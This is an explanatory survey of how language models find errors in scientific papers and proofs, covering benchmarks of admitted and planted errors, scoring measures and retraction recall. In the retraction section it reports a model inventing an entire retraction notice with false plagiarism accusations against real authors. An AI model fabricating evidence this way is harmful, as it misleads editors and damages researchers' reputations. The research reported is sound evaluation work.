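# Language models detecting errors in scientific papers and mathematical proofs

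## What counts as finding an error, and how it is scored

Language models can check a scientific paper or mathematical proof for mistakes and return a verdict or a list of objections. Authors can run these checks on their own drafts, and journals have begun to take an interest. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) mentions a partnership that will bring assessments by Refine.ink, a commercial checking tool, into the submission process of the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society.

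Error detection is needed for texts that no program can check mechanically, so someone has to read them and think. Software can verify a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, line by line. A natural-language proof, the kind mathematicians normally write, skips steps that the reader must fill in. An empirical paper may lack a control group or claim more than its data support.

Informal alignment arguments are texts of the same sort. They are prose arguments that some method would or would not make an AI system safe or keep it to its intended goals. People want models to check these arguments because they hope AI can help with research on its own risks. But some of the questions involved are what *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) calls conceptual, meaning that they have no accessible ground truth and no agreed method, though people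 can still make progress on them through argument.

### An early test

Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, wrote 13 short computer science papers, put one deliberate error into each, and gave them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. They tried three prompts. The first asked GPT-4 to check the claims, the second added a worked example, and the third gave it the paper a few sentences at a time. They collected three responses to each prompt and counted an error as found if any of the nine responses identified it. By that rule, GPT-4 found 7 of the 13 errors. Eight other models, which received only the first prompt, found none.

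The prompt affected whether GPT-4 found an error. One paper correctly stated that the average squared error of an estimate shrinks to zero, then concluded that the estimate must eventually equal the true function exactly. GPT-4 missed the bad inference when given the plain request, hinted at it in two of three responses after seeing a worked example, and explained it properly when it read the paper in pieces. None of the six papers whose errors it never found contained a full proof of the false claim. With no faulty step to catch, GPT-4 would have had to know from elsewhere that the claim could not be true.

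GPT-4's score of seven out of 13 looks less poor when compared with human reviewers' results. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent test papers with nine major methodological errors each to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper, and short training courses barely helped. The comparison is not fair, because GPT-4 had short texts with one error each and nine attempts.

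Liu and Shah scored one GPT-4 response as both a miss and a false alarm, even though it rejected a paper's false claim. The paper claimed a method for sorting a list in far fewer comparisons than the known minimum, provided the numbers met some unusual restrictions, including that each was a non-prime Fibonacci number. The claim is false because the restrictions don't change the minimum. GPT-4 rejected it because it concluded that so few numbers meet the restrictions that no list could have more than two entries, and it mistook 55 for a prime in reaching that conclusion.

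### Four tasks under one name

"Finding an error" covers at least four tasks: judging whether a text contains an error, locating it, explaining it correctly, and judging whether it matters. Studies differ in which of these they reward, which alone makes their scores hard to compare. A study that scores only the first task, for example, can give a model credit for correctly saying that a proof contains an error even if the model's explanation of the error is wrong.

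Verdicts on whether a proof is correct are the easiest answers to collect. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, asked six models to mark proofs of competition problems as correct or incorrect. With one strict prompt, most of the models accepted almost no flawed proofs. They may have found the flaws, or they may have been rejecting most proofs, and it is impossible to tell which from the verdicts alone. The human grades recorded only whether a proof was correct, not where it went wrong.

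Requiring a model to locate an error is a stricter test than asking whether a solution contains one. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of solutions to difficult mathematics problems, has human labels for every step, so a model can be scored on whether it judges each step correctly, whether it judges the whole solution correctly, and whether it identifies the first wrong step. A model can be marked correct on the whole solution even if it objects to a correct third step and misses the error in the seventh, because it still agrees with the human grader that the solution fails.

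An explanation gets credit if the model's flag (its report that a particular passage contains an error) describes the same mistake as the answer key. When there are hundreds of flags, researchers usually have another language model, called a model judge, decide whether they match. Litvak found the first automatic matching methods too crude, replaced them, and spot-checked the results. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) had models from three companies vote on each match, and all three agreed immediately in 93.5% of cases. This suggests that the judgments are consistent, but the three models could still misread a flag in the same way.

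Errors also differ in importance. Those that Zubeldia and colleagues put into papers range from a typo to an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper, and a reader would care far more about the second. Models do not reliably distinguish minor errors from important ones. In *LemmaBench* (2026), which tests models on lemmas from research mathematics, a model judge that went through proofs step by step tended to reject them for imprecisions that humans would find insignificant. In philosophical argument, correctness and importance can differ even more. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the objection that utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total welfare, breaks down when welfare is infinite. The objection is hard to fault, but it is nearly irrelevant against someone who has defended utilitarianism only for finite cases. Their raters therefore give separate scores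 for how central a criticism is, how well it succeeds, and whether its claims are correct.

### Where the answer key comes from

To score a model, researchers need some prior knowledge of the errors in a text. They have used mistakes that authors admitted, planted mistakes themselves, or relied on experts who graded the text.

An error that a paper's own authors have admitted is about as certain as an error gets, because they have the most to lose by admitting it. But authors admit only mistakes that somebody has already noticed, and a published paper may contain others. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) treats every flag outside the admitted list as false, on the ground that unlisted real errors are very unlikely, and so penalizes a model that finds one.

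Planting errors solves part of this problem, because the experimenter knows exactly what changed and still has the original for comparison. But the experimenter also decides how hard the test is. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the first batch was so easy that the models found every error immediately. Litvak made harder errors partly by deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how the main measure was calculated. Seven errors were missed by every system in the final test, and all seven were deletions.

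It is not known how closely inserted errors resemble natural ones, or how common each type of error is in real papers. Litvak drew evenly from a list of error types, so the score overstates the models' ability if the types they handle worst are the most common in practice. The original papers also had errors of their own. When a model flagged something other than an inserted error, only an expert could tell whether it was a false alarm or a real error, so Litvak did not measure false alarms.

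Experts can grade any text, including the proofs that models now produce in large numbers. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), judges labelled model-written proofs correct or incorrect and gave written reasons, following instructions on how many omissions a correct proof may have. They marked fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) used a scale from 0 to 7. More than 40% of its solutions received two independent grades, and graders who disagreed about partly correct work discussed it until they agreed. In both projects, the experts could see some model output while grading, which makes their grades slightly less independent. *The Open Proof Corpus* checked whether this affected the grades and found no significant effect.

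Experts agree much more often on whether a solution's end result is correct than on whether its logic is. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a collection of research-level problems, several mathematicians independently graded answers to 43 questions. Pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic, where coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. Some disagreements arose because the second grader did not know that a result the model cited was real and applied to the problem, and so marked a good solution wrong. The main graders were less likely to make this mistake because most had written the questions they graded, but a study that hires graders from outside the specialty lacks this protection.

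### Precision, recall and the base rate

Suppose a checker judges each of 100 arguments as sound or flawed, and 10 are flawed. If it flags 80% of the flawed arguments and mistakenly flags 20% of the 90 sound ones, it raises 8 correct flags and 18 false ones, so 31% of its flags are correct.

The standard measures are all calculated from four counts, in which "positive" means "contains an error". A true positive (TP) is a flawed item that the checker flags, and a false negative (FN) is a flawed item that it does not flag. A false positive (FP) is a correct item that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a correct item that it does not flag. The example has 8 TP, 2 FN, 18 FP and 72 TN.

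| Measure | Formula | The checker above | A checker that flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of real errors flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 8/10 = 80% | 100% |
| False-positive rate: share of correct items flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 18/90 = 20% | 100% |
| Precision: share of flags that are real errors | TP / (TP + FP) | 8/26 = 31% | 10% |
| Balanced accuracy: average of recall and the share of correct items accepted | ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | 80% | 50% |

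Recall should be read alongside the last column, because a checker that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless. Real systems show this problem to varying degrees. Litvak noticed that the systems that caught more planted errors also tended to make more comments overall. Repeated attempts have a similar effect. In Liu and Shah's test, the plain request alone caught 5 errors and raised a false alarm on one paper, while all three prompts together caught 7 and raised false alarms on two.

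Precision depends on something outside the checker, namely the base rate, the share of the items checked that really contain an error. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rb* / [*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)].

If half of the 100 arguments were flawed, the same checker would raise 40 true flags and 10 false ones, for a precision of 80%. If only 1 in 100 were flawed, its precision would drop to about 4%. Test sets often have far more errors than the texts people would want to check. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), for example, uses a set of proofs that is half correct and half incorrect by design. A precision figure from such a set does not apply to mostly sound work. To get back to 80% precision with 10 flawed arguments in 100, the checker could raise only 2 false flags among the 90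 sound ones, a false-positive rate of about 2%.

In this example, a pass from the checker is more useful than a flag. The checker passes 74 arguments, 2 of which are flawed, so a pass lowers the chance that an argument is flawed from 10% to under 3%. Whether that justifies reading 18 false objections depends on how long each one takes to dismiss.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure here. A checker that passes everything is right about 90 of the 100 arguments, while the working checker is right about only 80. Naik and colleagues instead use balanced accuracy, which gives a score of 50% for either passing everything or flagging everything. Balanced accuracy does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing models but also makes it easy to overestimate how reliable a checker's flags are. At 80% balanced accuracy, more than two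 flags in three can still be wrong, as in the example above.

Published numbers can be hard to compare because papers differ in what they call a "positive" and in what they divide by. Some reverse the meaning of "positive", so that in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* a false positive is an incorrect proof that the model accepts. When a model returns a list of objections to a long paper, the usual false-positive rate can't be calculated, because nobody can count the passages that the model rightly left alone. Zubeldia and colleagues use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of flags on clean copies that turned out to be false. By that definition, the checker in the example has a rate of 69%, compared with 20% under the ordinary definition.

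### Experts raise false alarms too

People also flag errors that don't exist. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes an exchange from November 2025 on a website that collects the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Wouter van Doorn posted progress on Problem 1102, which he had made without AI. Later that day, another commenter replied that the argument had a flaw.

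The commenter was Terence Tao, a prominent mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. After a quick exchange, van Doorn persuaded him that the argument was sound, and Tao wrote, "I see how your argument works now. Nice!"

One exchange is not enough to estimate an error rate for experts. Tao's objection did little harm, because the author was there to answer it and both men could follow the argument to the end. In *IMProofBench*, the second grader of some correct solutions did not know the cited result, and the models that wrote them had no chance to reply. The mistaken objection on the Erdős site led to a collaboration, and the following month van Doorn and Tao (2025), in *Growth rates of sequences governed by the squarefree properties of their translates*, answered several of Erdős's questions about such sets.

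## Errors that authors later admitted, and retracted papers

Authors sometimes admit their own mistakes. A mathematician who finds a gap in a proof can withdraw the paper from arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers before peer review, and leave a note explaining the error. A biologist might respond to a complaint on PubPeer, a website where anonymous readers comment on published work, by conceding that two images are the same. Son and colleagues used such admissions to build SPOT, a test made up of 83 papers with 91 admitted errors.

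### How SPOT works

Son and colleagues collected comments from PubPeer and selected papers withdrawn for critical errors from a collection of 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers. They first used GPT-4o to keep only comments that pointed to a particular section, figure, equation or table, which left 1,855 withdrawn papers and 25,378 PubPeer cases. GPT-4o then removed errors that a reader could find only with something outside the paper, such as a dataset, code or another paper containing the same image. Son and colleagues also dropped almost everything published before 2024, to make it less likely that models had been trained on the papers. That left 58 withdrawn papers and 215 PubPeer cases.

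The remaining cases were included only if an author had admitted the error. Withdrawing the paper counted as an admission, but a PubPeer comment counted only if an author had replied and accepted it. Human annotators checked that each error was still visible in the archived PDF and that a reader could identify it from the paper alone. A second group audited their work. Of the 91 errors kept, 59 had led to a correction and 32 to a retraction.

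Equations and proofs account for 37 of the errors, duplicated figures for 27 and mismatched data for 18. The other nine involve statistics, mislabelled materials or the set-up of an experiment. This mix does not reflect how common each type is in the literature, because Son and colleagues removed many of the duplicated figures that dominated the first collection.

The model receives the whole paper, on average about 13,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 17 or 18 images, and is told to list every error, saying where it is and what is wrong. The results depended heavily on how well the PDFs were converted into text. In an early attempt on a geometry paper, the conversion dropped some symbols from an integral, and both o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the missing symbols as the authors' mistakes. After GPT-4.1 repaired the conversion,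 o3 found no errors in the paper, even though its authors had withdrawn it because of a hidden assumption.

A flag counts as correct only if its location matches that of an admitted error and GPT-4.1, as judge, classifies both descriptions as concerning the same mistake. Every other flag counts as a false positive. Since most of the papers have one admitted error, this rule severely limits precision. A checker that made five flags per paper and found every admitted error would still have a precision of only about 22%.

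### What the models of 2025 found

Son and colleagues ran each of ten models eight times on every paper. The best model, o3, found 21.1% of the admitted errors, and 6.1% of its flags matched an admitted error. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second. It found 10.1% of the errors, and 3.1% of its flags matched one. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), found less than 1%.

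o3 found more errors when it was run several times. By a slightly different calculation, a single run found 18.4% of the errors, and four runs together found 37.8%. Four runs would have found only 18.4% if every run had found the same errors, and about 56% if every error had had the same 18.4% chance of being found on each run. The actual figure is roughly halfway between these, so o3 must have found some errors fairly consistently and others mostly by luck.

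Extra runs also bring extra false flags, as in Liu and Shah's test. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that raises ten flags per run and has a 10% chance of catching the critical error each time. After ten runs, a person must sort through about 100 flags to find one that matters.

Son and colleagues also report that the models' confidence was very low and only weakly related to their success. They did not ask the models how sure they were, however. They calculated confidence from the repeated runs. If *c* of the eight runs found an error, then the chance that *K* runs drawn from those eight would include at least one success is

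1 − C(8 − *c*, *K*) / C(8, *K*),

where C(*n*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* things from *n*. An error found in two of eight runs gets 25% for one draw and 79% for four. Out of 498 pairings of a model with a paper, only two reached full confidence, both with o3. This is evidence that the models were inconsistent. It doesn't tell a user whether to believe a model that says it is certain, which would require asking the model.

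The models' performance varied sharply by type of error. Within four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, found 44.4% of the duplicated figures and fewer than 5% of the errors in equations and proofs. For someone who wants a model to check arguments, o3's 62.6% is more informative than its overall score of 21.1%, though reaching 62.6% took four runs.

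The length of the papers was part of the difficulty. For 36 errors outside the equation and proof category, Son and colleagues gave the models only the page containing the error. Recall rose by 13.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.5 for o3. Users couldn't do this in practice because they wouldn't know which page contains the error.

Specialists also reviewed some of the problems the models flagged. In one mathematics paper, a gap in the core arguments invalidated most of the results, but o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both objected only to the one section the gap did not affect. In a materials science paper, o3 flagged a contradiction between an optimal acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 M and the 0.2 M the authors used in their experiments. The lower figure was the acid's concentration in the final mixture and the higher one was its concentration before mixing, but the authors had never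 written out the calculation that connects them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres, which made it 10,000 times too small. Son and colleagues describe this as the only real error they saw a model find that was not already listed.

Their examples probably include another real error that was counted against o3. A climate paper arguing that human emissions of carbon dioxide are negligible used a base-10 logarithm in a formula that needs a natural one. o3 caught that error, which the author had admitted. It also objected that the paper confused the few years a molecule of carbon dioxide stays in the air with the far longer time that a rise in concentration lasts. If o3 described the paper accurately, that is a well-known mistake, but it was not on the list of admitted errors.

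*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) tested models on 245 withdrawn arXiv papers, mostly in mathematics and physics. Each model could report up to five problems per paper. A reported problem counted as a match only if two model judges, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed that it matched the authors' stated reason for withdrawal. o3 found the admitted error in 48.2% of the papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39.2%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 11.0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported no problems in most of the papers.

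o3 made 4.8 flags per paper, so only about 10% of its flags hit an admitted error. Zhang and Abernethy also had the judges assess each flag on its merits, whether or not the authors had admitted the problem, and by that standard o3's precision was 29.5%. The difference helps explain why SPOT's precision is so far below that of later audits, in which someone assesses every flag.

The 29.5% is uncertain because no human expert checked it and the judges disagreed widely. o3's precision would have been 55.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge, and 36.9% with o3 alone judging its own flags. Gemini 2.5 Pro also applied a loose standard for matches. It once matched a complaint about an unnumbered equation to an admitted error in equation 13 because the two were "extremely likely" to be the same.

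### Where such tests stand in late 2026

Newer models do much better on the part of SPOT that involves mathematical reasoning. Jayaram and colleagues, most of them at Google, selected the 26 mathematics and computer science papers with errors in equations or proofs, which contained 29 such errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading each paper once, found 55.2% of the errors. The Paper Assistant Tool, a system built on the same model, found 26 of the 29 (89.7%).

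The tool divides a paper into overlapping segments and assigns more computation to the difficult ones. Review agents then check each segment in depth, with the full paper available as context. A final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates, and uses Google Search to catch references to papers or theorems that don't exist. In a paper on Banach spaces, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a false claim after a single reading, but the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

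Jayaram and colleagues compare these scores with o3's 21.1%, but the comparison exaggerates the progress. The 21.1% covers every type of error, including the duplicated figures that o3 never found. They also replaced SPOT's strict matching with a judge that accepts any logically equivalent description, and one of them checked each of its decisions by hand. Their judge is probably fairer, but o3's score was determined without it. Models with access to a search engine could also find the public withdrawal notices, so Zhang and Abernethy gave theirs no web access.

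Recall on SPOT also doesn't measure how many false flags the tool makes. Some evidence comes from authors who admitted errors that an earlier version found before they submitted to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. Of the 124 STOC authors who answered a survey, 11.6% said the tool had found a significant error in their theoretical results, meaning one that took more than an hour to fix. Among 733 ICML authors, the share was 35.4%.

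But only 55.8% of the STOC authors and 64.8% of the ICML authors described the feedback as mostly or entirely factual. One of the most frequent complaints was that the tool wrongly rejected proofs. The tool had reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, so the authors who replied may not be typical.

The largest recent test of this kind is MathErrataBench, which the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on its open language models. It uses 200 arXiv preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, the study of algorithms for approximate calculation. Most of its 717 issues come from corrections that authors made in later versions of their papers. An issue is a claim, definition, algorithm or proof step that is false, ill-defined, incomplete or unsupported. Typos and omitted routine algebra don't count.

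Eleven models each read every preprint once, and a language model judged which of the listed issues they had found. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 each found between 51% and 55%. Gemini-3.8-Flash found the fewest, at 21.6%. The ranking is rough because three of the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, ran at a medium reasoning setting, while the others ran at their maximum.

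Serious errors were easier to find than minor ones. The K2 Team rated 47 issues as serious, meaning that a repair would need an essentially new proof or a much weaker result, or that no repair was known. GPT-6 Astra found 45 of them. There were 72 issues that none of the 11 models found, of which 57 were minor and only one was serious.

The type of issue also made a difference:

| Kind of issue | Number | Found by the average model |
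|---|---|---|
| Theorem claims more than its proof shows | 93 | 55% |
| Broken proof step | 210 | 53% |
| Missing or violated premise | 173 | 44% |
| Faulty algorithm | 75 | 36% |
| Text claims more than the mathematics shows | 131 | 35% |
| Other false assertion | 35 | 32% |

One overclaim in the text is that shrinking a certain parameter makes a method converge faster than linearly, although the analysis proves only a linear rate for each fixed value. To catch it, a model has to compare the claim in the prose with the theorem. Informal alignment arguments can overclaim in the same way, but they have no theorem to check the prose against. GPT-6 Astra still found 74.0% of these overclaims, while the next best model found 45.0%.

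MathErrataBench measures only recall, so it does not penalize extra flags. GPT-6 Astra made about 15 flags per paper, against 2 to 7 for the other models, and some of its lead may come from flagging more. It found 2.8 listed issues per paper, and nobody has counted how many of the other 12 or so flags are real errors missing from the list and how many are false alarms.

Finding most errors is also not enough to show that a paper has none. GPT-6 Astra found every listed issue in only 46% of the papers, and it also got the severity and type of every issue right in only 12%. Repeated runs don't necessarily find the missed errors. On another set of mathematics papers that their authors had corrected, described in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), two checking methods still missed roughly 40% of the admitted errors after eight runs.

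All of these tests rely on public corrections and withdrawals, so a model might recall an error from its training data instead of finding it. Zhang and Abernethy consider this unlikely, because models rarely memorize documents that appear only a few times in that data.

### Remembering a retraction

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) gives some support to that view. Thelwall gave three open-weight models, running without internet access, the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted a great deal of attention online, and asked whether each article had been retracted. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

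GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. All three models recognised the same 14 of the 161 articles, where chance would predict about half an article, so these were not lucky guesses. All three missed 125 others. When a model denied that an article had been retracted, it often gave the reason that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, as if it had searched the text and not its memory.

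The models also tended to give wrong reasons when they recognised a retraction. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a famous paper on superconductivity near room temperature to data fabrication and doubts about reproducibility. According to the journal's notice, the paper misdescribed where the materials came from, what the researchers measured and how they processed the data, and there were also concerns about the reliability of the electrical measurements.

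These results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which are larger and may have memorized more. But they make it less likely that most of the success on SPOT or MathErrataBench comes from memorization, since the withdrawal of an ordinary preprint gets far less publicity than the cases Thelwall chose.

False claims of retraction were rare. Thelwall gave the same models 34,070 articles that had not been retracted, from eight journals of the publisher MDPI. Given the full texts, the models made 55 false claims and 48,977 correct denials, an error rate of 0.11%. In another 46,968 cases they gave no answer or an answer in an unusable format, so the rate applies to only about half of the attempts.

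Given only titles and abstracts, the models falsely claimed a retraction 28 times and correctly denied one 48,803 times, a false-claim rate of about 0.06%. Even this low rate matters when retractions are rare. If one article in 1,000 were retracted and a model identified 18% of those, more than three in four of its retraction claims would be false.

Some of the false claims came with invented evidence. For one article in a mathematics journal, a model produced an entire retraction notice in which only the article's title was correct. The notice included an accusation that the authors had copied text, equations and figures from a list of papers, and a claim that an independent review had found mathematical inconsistencies. It also had a different journal's name, an incomplete identifier and a signature line for the editor-in-chief.

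### Seeing from the text that a paper is unsound

Thelwall wondered whether the models made the false claims because they had detected errors in the articles. He asked the same models whether each MDPI article contained clear errors in its research methods, and told them not to mention anything they were unsure about. They answered yes for 58% to almost 100% of the articles, depending on the model and the journal. Gemma 3 reported clear errors in at least 97% of the articles in every journal.

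Thelwall checked 30 of the articles by hand. Some of the claims were wrong, and others were correct but trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Two were plausible but too complex for him to settle. The models that almost never labelled an article as retracted reported flaws in nearly every article, so neither answer would help an editor decide which articles to investigate.

Few studies have tested whether a language model can tell retracted papers from sound ones by finding errors in their full texts. Both SPOT and the test by Zhang and Abernethy contain only papers with admitted errors, so they can't show how a model would treat comparable papers without such errors. The most similar studies predict retraction from signs other than errors.

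Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025), in *Pub-Guard-LLM*, used more than 12,000 biomedical articles, both retracted and not, but gave their models only the title, the abstract and information about the authors, institutions and journal. Models without special training tended to call every article sound. After training on 10,000 examples, a small model reached an average F1 score of 76.2, compared with 36.6 for a general-purpose model of the same family. (F1 combines precision and recall into a single figure out of 100, and is low if either is low.)

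These predictions are useful for screening submissions, but they do not detect errors. They drew partly on information about the authors, including how often other researchers cite them. Chen and colleagues found that this information improved the predictions but could also bias them, which could harm little-known researchers whose work is sound.

*Retractions Revisited* (Markowitz, 2026) compared the full texts of 800 papers retracted for fraud with those of 800 unretracted papers, matched by journal and year. Markowitz trained statistical classifiers to separate the two groups by their language, not to check the science. A classifier that used five measures of obscure writing was right 60.7% of the time, and one that used individual words and word pairs was right 75.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The fraudulent papers had, for example, fewer adjectives and fewer words like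 "but" and "without".

Such differences are real but too weak to act on. One of the classifiers, which used more than 100 linguistic features, caught 75% of the fraudulent papers and wrongly flagged 32% of the others. If 1 paper in 100 were fraudulent, about 2% of the papers it flagged would be fraudulent.

A better reader would not necessarily solve this, because many retracted papers contain no visible error. If researchers invent measurements and analyse them properly, the methods, tables and conclusions can all agree even though the experiment did not happen as described. Chen and colleagues note that the publisher Hindawi's journals retracted about 8,000 papers in 2023 because they came from paper mills. These businesses produce fraudulent papers for sale, so they have an incentive to make the papers look ordinary.

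Some honest mistakes also can't be found by reading the paper. Zhang and Abernethy started with 2,190 withdrawn papers whose authors seemed to have specified the error, and kept 1,225 after manually reading the withdrawal comments. They excluded, among others, papers withdrawn because of a bug in the code, unreliable raw data, an error in another paper that the work relied on, or new observations. Son and colleagues removed similar cases when they built SPOT.

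Those exclusions make the test fair, since no reader could find such errors in the text. They also mean that a recall of 77% or 90% applies only to errors that a reader could find. Fabrication sometimes leaves traces, such as an image that appears twice in one paper under different labels. But a checker could have followed every step of the reasoning in the superconductivity paper and still not known where the samples came from.

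## Errors planted in papers, and false alarms on clean copies

Unlike the tests of admitted errors, a test with planted errors can also include the original papers. Researchers can then measure both whether the checker finds the planted errors and how often it raises false alarms on the clean copies.

### How to plant an error

Liu and Shah wrote their 13 faulty papers by hand. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) automated the work, starting from 623 papers that the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted in 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT 5 each listed the main claims of every paper. For each claim, the model then edited one or more passages so that the claim no longer held but the paper still looked plausible.

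One of the papers was about reviewers who collude by bidding to review one another's work. It found that colluders could escape detection and still get up to 30% of the papers they wanted. In its experiments, a bid doubled the score that matches a reviewer to a paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the formula so that a bid added only 0.1. In one dataset, a bid would raise an average score of 0.26 to 0.52 under the original formula, but only to 0.36 under the altered one. Bids should therefore help colluders much less, yet the altered paper still gives the original success rates.

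Xi and colleagues discarded most of the planted errors before the test. The model that wrote an error also judged whether it was valid and whether a reviewer would find it too easily. A fresh copy of the model, told that a claim had been broken, then read the altered paper, and Xi and colleagues discarded every error it found. Only 7% of GPT 5's 9,154 errors remained, compared with 39% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4,025. The discarded errors were mostly trivial algebra, direct contradictions within the paper, obviously unworkable methods, and violations of well-known principles. Xi and colleagues then dropped files that would not compile and kept one error per paper from each model, which left 713 pairs of a paper and an error. In a sample of 59 errors from each model, human annotators accepted 57 of GPT 5's and 53 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's as real scientific errors.

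Five models then read the altered PDFs and returned up to ten suspect passages each, most serious first. GPT 5 located the planted error in 39.1% of cases and DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 in 35.2%, while the other three located it in 19.8% to 23.4%. Some of this gap arose because GPT 5 and DeepSeek typically returned nine passages and Gemini 2.5 Pro only four. When only the first three passages counted, the models located the error in 12.6% to 19.2% of cases. No model listed the planted error first in more than 9% of cases.

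The scoring was lenient, because a model only had to quote the right passage, not explain what was wrong with it. Passages that the error affected indirectly also counted. In the collusion paper, these were the sentences that report the colluders' success, so a model could have earned credit by doubting the headline result for an unrelated reason.

All five models did worse on the errors GPT 5 wrote than on those Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, found 15.5% of GPT 5's errors and 25.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT 5 may write subtler errors because it is a stronger model, or its errors may have been harder to find because it discarded far more of them as too easy. Xi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

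GPT 5 found 30.9% of its own surviving errors, though it had missed all of them during filtering. The second test was scored more leniently, but some of these successes were probably also luck, as with o3's repeated runs on SPOT.

### Twelve systems on 30 recent preprints

FLAWS has no clean copies, so it can't show how many of the other passages the models returned were false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues built a benchmark from 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints that appeared after every tested model's training cutoff. Each paper had a clean copy and three altered copies, and each altered copy had one error of each of four types. One paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, which left 357 errors.

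The errors came in three levels of severity. These examples from the astrophysics papers show the lowest and the highest:

| Type | Subtle | Blatant |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | A cited figure of 14.3% becomes 16.5% | A cited upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays becomes a lower limit |
| Numbers | The top of a range is 0.35 in the abstract and 0.34 in the body | A sample of 14 galaxies becomes 140 in the abstract |
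| Mathematics | A minor term changes sign | A standard formula from relativity gains a square root |
| General | "Effect" becomes "affect" | The abstract says computing costs rise steeply, and the body says they rise only mildly |

Zubeldia and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with two prompts. One was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the other was nearly 6,000 words of instructions on what to check and how. They gave the same prompts to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7 and could also run programs and download papers.

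They also tested their own reviewing system, Skepthical, which has four parts. One checks central equations with computer algebra, and another recalculates the paper's numbers in Python. A third downloads cited papers and checks whether they support what the author says about them. In the fourth, models from three companies read the paper as a whole.

The table gives the percentage of errors found, with astrophysics first and machine learning second:

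| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 70.6 / 76.7 |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61.3 / 81.1 |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61.0 / 73.3 |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 60.5 / 63.9 |
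| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 36.7 / 43.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 11.9 / 11.1 |

The choice of model mattered most. Given the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 had a detection rate about 50 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's in both fields. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free online service, found 40.7% of the astrophysics errors.

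Two small open-weight models trained specially for this kind of work found fewer than 3% of the errors in either field. One was OpenReviewer-8B, trained on about 79,000 conference reviews. The other was the detector from PaperAudit-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Tu and colleagues that plants errors in machine-learning papers. Both did almost as badly on machine-learning papers, the field they were trained on, as on astrophysics papers.

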